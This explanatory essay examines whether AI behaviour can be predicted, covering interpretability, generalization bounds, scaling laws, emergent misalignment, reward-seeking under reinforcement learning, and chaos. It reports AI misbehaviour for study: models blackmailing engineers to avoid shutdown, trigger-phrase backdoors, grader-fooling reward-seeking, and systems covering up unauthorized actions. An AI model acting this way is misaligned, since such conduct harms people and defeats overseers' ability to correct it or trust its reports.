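Developers can inspect a network's internals for a rule that would change its behaviour on some date, which nobody can do with gravity. A model whose behaviour depends on the date must contain something that responds to the date. If developers could show that nothing in the network carries information about the date to the output, they would rule out every date-dependent rule, however many there are.

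Arvan replies that researchers learn what parts of a network do by watching them in a limited set of situations, so the same riddle applies. Anthropic isolated millions of concepts inside a model, but he denies that this "mapped the mind" of the model, because it may always learn misaligned concepts later. But a model with frozen weights can learn only from the text it processes, and if developers train it further, they can test it again.

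One answer on the LessWrong page notes that engineers often establish facts about a device without testing every case. Nobody could test a computer chip's division circuit on every pair of numbers in a lifetime. After a faulty divider cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to mathematical proof, and it avoided another major recall over a design mistake for the next three decades. This refutes the claim that we can only ever have a finite number of tests. The example is less encouraging for language models, because Intel's engineers designed the divider to carry out known steps, while nobody designed the steps inside a trained network.

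Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from inside a network. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, favour methods such as activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. They expect these methods to expose deceptive reasoning that behavioural tests may miss, but admit that the methods are hard to apply to large models. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that look for beliefs or intentions inside a network are too fragile on their own and should be grounded in what models do. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and that different teams mapping the same model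 got different results.

Researchers can also plant a hidden objective in a model and test whether others can find it. In a project that Johannes Treutlein describes, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden misaligned objective and asked teams who didn't know what it was to investigate. The organisers know the answer, so they can score the teams. The scores are only indirect evidence of how well investigators would find objectives that nobody planted, which may be harder to detect.

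Arvan's first step is a roughly accurate description of what researchers can currently do with large models, but it doesn't prove that they can never do better.

### How the number of rules weakens the evidence

Learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general rules from examples, gives the number of candidate rules a precise role. Suppose someone lists N candidate rules in advance, draws m examples independently at random, and trains a system until it follows a rule on the list that gets every example right. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, the rule's error rate on further examples from the same source is at most

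(ln N + ln(1/d)) / m

The proof starts with a rule whose error rate is above ε. It gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With N candidate rules, the chance that at least one rule with an error rate above ε gets all m examples right is therefore at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to d and solving for ε gives the bound.

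If 300 yes-or-no choices determine the rule, ln N is about 208. With 100,000 examples and d = 0.01, the error rate is at most (208 + 4.6)/100,000, or about 0.2%. A modest amount of data can therefore give a strong guarantee even with about 10^90 possible rules, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of N. With 600 choices, N would be squared, but the bound would rise only to about 0.4%.

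For a trillion 16-bit weights, ln N is about 1.1 × 10^13. The bound is above 100%, and so uninformative, until m exceeds about 10^13. Getting it down to 1% would take about 10^15 examples. The model may still make few errors, but reasoning this way from the number of weights and the fit to the training data can't show that it will.

N appears in the bound because training selects a rule using the same examples that later serve as evidence for it. With enough candidates, a bad one may well fit those examples by luck. If developers draw fresh examples after finishing the system, there is only one candidate, so ln N is 0 and the number of possible designs doesn't affect the bound. If the system then makes no errors on 100,000 fresh examples, its error rate is below about 0.005%, with 99% confidence, however many weights it has. Even if the developers tried 1,000 finished versions on the same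 fresh examples and kept one that made no errors, ln N would be only about 7.

### Tighter bounds for language models

Researchers have still tried to get useful guarantees from training data alone, partly to explain why such large networks do well on new text. Their main idea is to stop treating all rules as equal. Before seeing the data, they give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replace ln N with ln(1/P(h)). Rules with a high weight then get a tighter bound. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a version that allows for errors on the training data:

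R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2m]

Here R̂(h) is the average loss (a measure of error) on the training data, R(h) is the expected loss, and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. The weight P(h) roughly halves with each additional bit needed to store the model in compressed form, so models that compress well get better guarantees.

Lotfi and colleagues applied this idea to Meta's LLaMA models, using 1.2 trillion tokens and storing each weight in two to four bits. At two bits per weight, the version with 70 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10^11 bits, and the square-root term is about 0.20. At 16 bits per weight it would be about 0.57. The resulting bounds were the first for models in practical use to be non-vacuous, meaning better than guessing the next token at random. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) had achieved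 this only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text.

Adding weights does not necessarily loosen such bounds. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the training data grows with the model. As these models grow, their loss varies less from token to token and each weight stores less information, which lowers the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between performance on training text and on new text.

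*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active features, around 10^4, instead of its weights. With 200,000 samples, this gives an upper bound on loss of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound is worse than guessing. The method improves on counting weights, but a model that only just met these bounds would write nonsense.

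Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is easier to bound when it changes few numbers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives bounds of 0.918 to 0.822 for Llama-2 models with small trainable additions, where any bound below 1 counts as non-vacuous. Larger additions raised the bound to 1.071. The paper also proposes certifying an adaptation as safe if its bound is below 1, but this threshold is far too generous because a bound just below 1 rules out almost nothing. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) obtains reasonably tight bounds for a hate speech classifier trained on top of a language model. The choice of formula also affects how tight a bound is. For language models that grade other models' answers, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) found that alternatives to the best formula gave bounds that were looser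 by 0.015 to 0.069 on average, on a loss scale of 0 to 1.

The results for whole language models also concern something narrower than behaviour. Lotfi and colleagues prove a bound on predicting the next token after contexts that occurred in the training text, if that token were drawn again from the real-world distribution. They state that the bound doesn't cover new contexts. Because it is an average over tokens, it is also a poor guide to rare disasters. They found looser guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA than for the originals, though people mostly use models for conversation.

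### Conditions that never varied

All these guarantees assume that the examples come from conditions like those the system will be used in. Aaronson and colleagues show that this assumption can be relaxed. If every sort of failure that would be common in use was at least a tenth as likely during training, slightly more than ten times as many examples give the same guarantee. But if the system will be used in situations that could never have come up in training, this method may give no guarantee, however many examples there are.

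They do better with rules that depend on only a few features of the input. A rule learned from enough examples will then keep working after a drastic change in the world, provided that the features used by the learned rule and by the correct one vary together as before. Not knowing in advance which features matter adds little to the number of examples needed, because the addition grows with the logarithm of the number of features. However, the guarantee fails if the learned rule uses a feature that never changed during training, like the red pixel. A network that reversed its answers when that pixel was yellow would get every such photo wrong, even though it had classified every training photo correctly.

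This remaining part of Arvan's argument is a serious problem. His own example is among the easier cases, because a language model has no clock and learns the date from the text it receives, so testers can write in any date they like. Trying a prompt with every day of the next ten years takes fewer than 4,000 runs. Real power over people is much harder to vary, because testers can only simulate it. A model that recognises simulations could follow a rule that makes it behave differently in all of them than in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal that rule. Developers would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the network about whether its behaviour depends on recognising a test.

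## Predicting from the design choices what training will produce

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting whether it will blackmail someone.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

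Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the resources used in training. A well-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to several hundred training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are constants, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in the published fit.

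Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade weights against data. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because otherwise moving some compute from one to the other would lower the loss. Both terms then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, which gives loss as a function of compute alone:

L(C) = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.15

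Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above E.

Developers forecast the loss of a large run by fitting the curve to small ones. Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, end with losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The loss fell by 0.30 and then by 0.21, which is 70% as much. At the same ratio, the next fall should be about 0.15, so a run with ten times the compute of the third should end at about 2.04. OpenAI used this kind of extrapolation to predict the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

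The constants apply only to the recipe that produced them, so a developer who changes the data or the architecture has to run the small experiments again. These experiments take little compute compared with the large run. They already include most of the interactions between design choices, so nobody has to understand how all the choices interact.

### Forecasting performance on tasks

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), forecasts of task performance have been much noisier than forecasts of loss, though task accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments.

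Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found such a curve in 130 training runs at Apple. If Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, then

−ln Q = A/C^α

with different constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that random guessing counts as zero. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A model that scores 6% would then rise to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%, so progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

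They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing because those results were too noisy. The method therefore has little usable data when the small models can't do a task at all, which is when a forecast of a new ability would be most useful.

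No single curve fits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. Instead of a fixed formula, it uses a small neural network trained on the histories of other models. On 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) includes the length of the model's input text in its predictions, since this also affects performance.

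Loss is a particularly poor guide when the models come from different families. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. They measured agreement with the true order using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text scored only 0.36. A better method ran each model on solutions written by a stronger model, and recorded how uncertain its predictions were at each token and how highly it ranked the token that came next. A combination of these measurements scored 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to choose the combination.

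The same method can predict the effect of a design choice. Patel and colleagues compared 25 collections of training text for a model with a billion weights. They trained models with 4 to 90 million weights on each collection and used them to predict which would work best for the larger model. The resulting ranking was as good as one from ordinary benchmark tests on small models, and took about 10,000 times less compute. They also forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of earlier methods. However, they cite a finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably.

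### What averages leave out

All these forecasts concern averages over many tokens or questions. Suppose a model receives a certain kind of dangerous request once in every billion tokens, and its probability of refusing falls from 99% to 1%. The loss on that one token rises by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000000046. No scaling law is accurate enough to detect that. Similarly, if a benchmark score on 1,000 questions rises from 70% to 72%, the new model might have got 20 more questions right, or 120 more right and 100 newly wrong.

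Krajewski and colleagues describe how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But performance on some individual problems did not follow the trend, and larger models sometimes did worse on them.

Models with identical designs can also behave differently. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the seed. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences that swapped subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy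 on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in language, medical records, genetics and images. Models for detecting eye disease, for instance, performed about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but less consistently on those from a type of camera they had not been trained on. The training data underdetermined how the models should treat the new camera, so their behaviour there depended partly on the random seed.

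Seeds can have large effects in small modern models too. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion weights, 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria for choosing it. The request for a reward had two wordings, each used with 30 seeds. Every run ended differently. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, but afterwards some versions claimed to be other models, and one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. Some claimed to have feelings, and others wrote incoherent text.

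Zhong calls this a toy project, and its design makes divergence more likely. Nothing outside the model decided which answers were good, so a chance difference early in training could reinforce itself. Developers of commercial models normally supply the rewards themselves, which should keep runs more alike. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models also agreed closely wherever the training data determined the answer. A developer can find out which behaviours depend on the random seed by training several small models with different seeds and comparing them, but repeating the largest runs would be very expensive.

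### The boundary where training fails

Some settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, can make training fail altogether. Suppose a model has a single weight x and its loss is x²/2. Each update turns x into (1 − η)x, where η is the learning rate. If η is between 0 and 2, x gets closer to its best value, zero. If η is above 2, x grows in size without limit. The boundary between these outcomes is a single point, η = 2, which is easy to calculate.

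For neural networks, it can be hard to predict from the settings even whether training will succeed. In 2024, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained very small networks with many combinations of settings, such as separate learning rates for two layers, and mapped which combinations worked. The boundary between success and failure was fractal, meaning that it kept showing new detail as he zoomed in. This held over more than ten orders of magnitude in every configuration he tested. Close to the boundary, a change in the tenth decimal place of a learning rate could decide whether training succeeded.

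This is the clearest evidence that tiny changes in a design choice can have large effects, but its practical importance is limited. Developers set learning rates exactly, so there is no measurement error. When training diverges, the loss rises sharply, so developers notice quickly and can restart with a lower learning rate. Away from the boundary, small changes do not turn success into failure. Sohl-Dickstein's map also records only whether training worked, so it can't show whether two successful runs from opposite ends of the safe region produce models that behave alike.

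### Emergent misalignment

A failure that developers may not notice is more worrying. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. But when asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or praised Nazis. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

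The effect depended on why the code was insecure. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the same sort of code did not produce broad misalignment. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

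Before publishing, the team tested whether experts would have foreseen the result. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. The survey was informal, and the researchers didn't give probabilities that could be scored. But they study how training goes wrong professionally, and the findings surprised them even though the experiment changed only one thing about a familiar model.

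Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later helped explain the effect by finding patterns of activity inside such models that correspond to different personas, or characters a model can play. One of them, a toxic persona, strongly controlled emergent misalignment and helped to predict which models would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misalignment. Developers can therefore look for this effect, but knowing about it doesn't help them with similar effects that nobody has discovered yet.

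### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards, making highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Some of its effects are surprisingly regular. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how it changes the tables of weights in a model's layers. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but they could replace the changes to such a table with ones calculated from two lists of 4,000 numbers, multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other, and still keep over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This held across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. They also extrapolated the final change in the weights from the early part of a run, which kept over 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster.

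These percentages measure performance on reasoning tasks, not which other traits the model picks up during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate this subject with quantities that researchers can test.

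A textbook-style model, much simpler than the framework, shows how such a pressure can work. Suppose a share q of a model's attempts have some trait, and that these attempts earn Δ more reward on average than the rest. If each update changes the log-odds of the trait in proportion to this advantage, then after t updates

ln(q_t/(1 − q_t)) = ln(q_0/(1 − q_0)) + ηΔt

where η is the size of each step. With ηΔ = 0.01, a trait that starts in one attempt in 10,000 appears in half of them after about 920 updates. A developer who tested the model at the start would probably never have seen it.

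Suppose two traits compete during training. One is a trick that works in a single environment and starts in 1% of attempts there. The other is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and producing that. It works in every environment but starts in only 0.01% of attempts. Both have the same advantage where they work. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the trick appears in about 99% of attempts and reward-seeking in 1%. But if developers spread the 1,000 updates over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick is reinforced by only 100 updates and ends at about 0.8%, slightly below its starting rate. Reward-seeking is reinforced by all 1,000 and reaches about 68%.

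Van der Weij and colleagues' framework similarly predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the diversity of training were plotted on logarithmic axes, a nearly straight line separated the runs that ended in reward-seeking from those that didn't. Multiplying the diversity of training by a roughly fixed factor could therefore offset making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start.

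Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions favoured the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the two models differ in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning may not always increase reward-seeking.

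### Changing behaviour on purpose

Developers can also start with the behaviour they want and look for training that produces it. Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which was nearly all conversations and included very little of a model using tools on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

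Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
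| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The first row of examples is the most useful for prediction. Its examples all showed an assistant resisting the kind of temptation that appeared in the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. Training on advice to people in difficulty, where the model itself had no temptation to resist, reduced the rate far more with much less data. Success on the test was also a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader safety training.

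Of the choices Kutasov and colleagues compared, the quality of the answers in the training data mattered most. The final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, reduced misbehaviour from 19% to 1%. An earlier step that improved the users' questions had little effect. Making the data more varied by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also sped up improvement on the tests, even though the tools were useless for the task. This is consistent with the prediction that varied training encourages reward-seeking, because variety strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded everywhere, which may include fooling graders if that works in many environments. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it.

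What a model learned earlier can change the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, one set for each, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning for reasoning largely selects among strategies the model already met in its original training text, and can teach it to use different ones for different problems. So a developer who knows only the last stage of training may badly misjudge its results. For the behaviours in these studies, a forecaster learns more from the content of the data and what the rewards favour than from a count of all the design choices.

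Kutasov and colleagues mostly found what worked by trying many datasets and measuring the results, several of which surprised them. They admit they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, which limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. They also tested mainly small and medium-sized models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months later at the same company, is less encouraging, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

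## Calculating how far ahead finite precision allows prediction

Someone who knows exactly how a system works may still be unable to forecast it for long. If the system amplifies small differences, any error in measuring its starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. A short formula gives a rough estimate of how long this takes.

### Chaos in a one-line rule

A simple process starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping the whole-number part whenever the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, in a cycle of four. A forecaster, however, might measure the starting number as 0.301.

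| Step | True value | Forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.744 |

By step 8 the forecast is useless, although the rule is deterministic and the forecaster applied it without a mistake.

Writing the number in binary shows why. At each step, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. *Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that predicting the number t steps ahead to k binary digits therefore requires t + k digits of the starting value. Someone who knows only the first 20 digits has no idea where the number will be after 20 steps. Similarly, a program that stored 0.3 to 53 binary places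 would delete them all in 53 steps and give 0 from then on, while the true value kept cycling.

This rule is chaotic because small differences grow exponentially while the states stay within bounds. If the forecaster never dropped the whole-number part, the number would grow without bound, doubling at every step along with the error, so the forecast would always be off by the same third of a percent.

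### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, L, is the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. If a tiny difference grows from d₀ to d_t over t steps, then

L = (1/t) ln(d_t/d₀)

where t is large and the difference stays tiny throughout. The doubling rule multiplies differences by 2 at every step, so L = ln 2, or about 0.69. A system with many variables has a separate exponent for each of several directions, but the largest soon dominates because almost any error lies partly in the direction that grows fastest. A positive value is a mark of chaos.

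Suppose the initial error is e and the largest error anyone can tolerate is D. After t steps the error is about e × exp(Lt), where exp is the exponential function. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when this equals D. Dividing by e and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/L) ln(D/e)

With L = 0.1 per step and D = 1, an initial error of 10^-7, roughly the relative rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number, gives a horizon of about 161 steps. An error of 10^-16, roughly that of a 64-bit number, gives about 368. A billionfold gain in precision therefore adds only 207 steps, or 23 for each tenfold gain. Halving L, by contrast, would double the horizon at any precision.

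*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) recommends comparing forecasts of different systems in units of the Lyapunov time, 1/L, which here is ten steps, and notes that the horizon also depends on the simulation algorithm. A computer adds rounding errors during the simulation, so even a perfect measurement of the starting state may not give a perfect forecast.

Even a very precise measurement allows only a short prediction in pinball. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a frictionless table with three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit a disc at slightly different points on its curved surface, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disc, they are at least five times as far apart. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10^-10 metres, about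 the width of an atom, grows to 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm, which is enough to make the ball miss a disc it should have hit in the centre. Better instruments would not help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more precisely its position is measured.

The formula is only a rough guide for more realistic systems. Boffetta and colleagues call it "too naive to be of actual relevance" in such cases, partly because L is a long-run average. Suppose a system repeatedly leaves differences unchanged for 68 steps and then multiplies them by 1,000 on the 69th. Its average L is 0.1, so with e = 0.01 and D = 1 the formula gives a horizon of 46 steps. But the forecast actually fails at the next jump, which may be anywhere from 1 to 69 steps away.

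Their other objection is that L describes how fast infinitesimal differences grow, while real errors have a definite size and may grow at a different rate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this matters for turbulent air, where errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from eddies 500 km across to eddies 1,000 km across, and each halving of the size shortens the time by 37%. An error then takes 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ..., or about 2.7 days, to grow from the tiniest eddies to 1,000 km. Better measurements could not extend the forecast beyond that, whereas the formula implies they could extend it indefinitely.

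### What remains predictable

Some long-run properties of the system can still be predicted after its exact state is lost. For almost every starting number, 10% of the values produced by the doubling rule eventually fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, and their long-run average is 0.5. Exceptions include starting numbers such as 0.3, which leads to only four values.

Ranges can be even easier to predict. Another chaotic rule turns x into 3.9x(1 − x). Its output is never above 0.975, since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4. From any starting number strictly between 0 and 1, the sequence soon enters the range from about 0.095 to 0.975 and can never leave it. Such a system has an attractor, a set of states that it approaches from many starting points. A forecaster can know the attractor without knowing where in it the system will be at step 1,000.

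Averages are less dependable when a system can settle into several kinds of behaviour or when its statistics drift. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that chaos in living brains often behaves this way. Small initial differences may then change how often something happens as well as when it happens.

### Steering without a long forecast

A forecaster who can take new measurements needs much less precision than one who must predict from a single measurement. With L = 0.1, predicting a system's behaviour a million steps ahead would require an initial error below 10^-43,000, which no instrument could achieve. But measuring the system every 100 steps with an error of 10^-7 keeps the error below about 0.0022 for as long as the measurements continue. Boffetta and colleagues calculate that these updates need an average of L/ln 2 bits of information per step, or about 0.14 bits here.

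Regular corrections make it possible to steer the system. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target doubles every second. Once a second, a controller measures the deviation to within 0.001 and pushes the machine back by the measured amount. At most 0.001 of deviation remains, which grows to at most 0.002 before the next correction. The machine therefore stays within 0.002 of its target indefinitely, and the controller never needs to forecast more than one second ahead. If the controller stopped, the deviation could exceed 1 after ten seconds.

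*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the data-rate theorem, which gives the minimum rate at which a controller needs information. For a noise-free linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in all the unstable directions. A deviation that doubles every second therefore requires one bit per second, and two that double independently require two. For other systems, the minimum can depend on whether the controller must hold the system at a point or only keep it within a region.

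Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In 1990, physicists showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments to a single setting can hold a chaotic system near any one of many regular cycles that it would otherwise soon leave. Experimenters did this with a physical system the same year and switched between two cycles at will, without equations for how the system worked.

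Larger systems are harder to steer. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes a method that runs many forecasts from slightly different starting states, picks the best and worst outcomes, and uses the difference between them to decide where to push. Earlier research had shown that this works in toy models of the atmosphere, but according to the paper, there was no known published attempt in a realistic simulation. Steering a real storm would also require a way to push the air.

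### The argument over pinball

AI Impacts argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee. Its extreme example is a story in which an AI, confined to a box, says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for people to follow, which ends with the AI's machines killing everyone. AI Impacts considers such a plan ridiculous because the outcome will depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain, but it adds that few people's views on AI safety depend on such stories. It thinks chaos most affects arguments about how far AI could surpass human abilities and whether anyone could simulate a whole human brain. If a task depends on predicting something chaotic, even the best possible performance may be poor, which leaves a superintelligence less room to outperform people.

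Heninger used this reasoning to argue that chaos limits a pinball player's skill, because without prediction nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also explained that professionals get high scores by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the discs.

One critic replied that professional pinball players can play for days without losing a ball, and that fatigue is the main thing that stops them. A player who can prevent the second bounce doesn't need to predict the thirteenth. Others pointed out that a player who only cared about the score could add more flippers, guide the ball with a magnet or tamper with the machine. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which is chaotic when it swings freely but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

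The critics are right about skill, because Heninger's calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches, and players hit the ball repeatedly during a game. But AI Impacts notes that to steer a chaotic system, a controller must act faster than the Lyapunov time and be able to push on whatever the chaos is amplifying. If the important differences begin with single molecules inside a brain, nobody can correct them by sending emails. The boxed AI cannot meet these requirements if its plan depends on one remark and no further contact, so that plan fails. An AI that stays in touch with people can revise its plan when events go differently than it expected.

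Researchers disagree about how much advantage greater intelligence gives over long periods. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that greater intelligence helps most with short-term goals. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work they considered longer-term. They concluded that people helped by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. The Swedish data are also weak evidence, because voters and company boards choose people for charisma and connections as well as intelligence.

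*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the world's predictable patterns, and there is little reason to believe they have.

A more modest use for chaos theory is to reject proposals that cannot work. Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) observes that it is hard to be certain a physical system is chaotic and not just poorly understood. But the equations behind a proposed solution can be inspected, and reality is unlikely to be simpler than they are. Suppose a company proposed to check an AI agent by simulating a year of its dealings with customers, word for word. If the company's own model of the customers turned out to be chaotic, the simulation could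 at best provide examples of what might happen.

### People predicting an AI, and an AI predicting people

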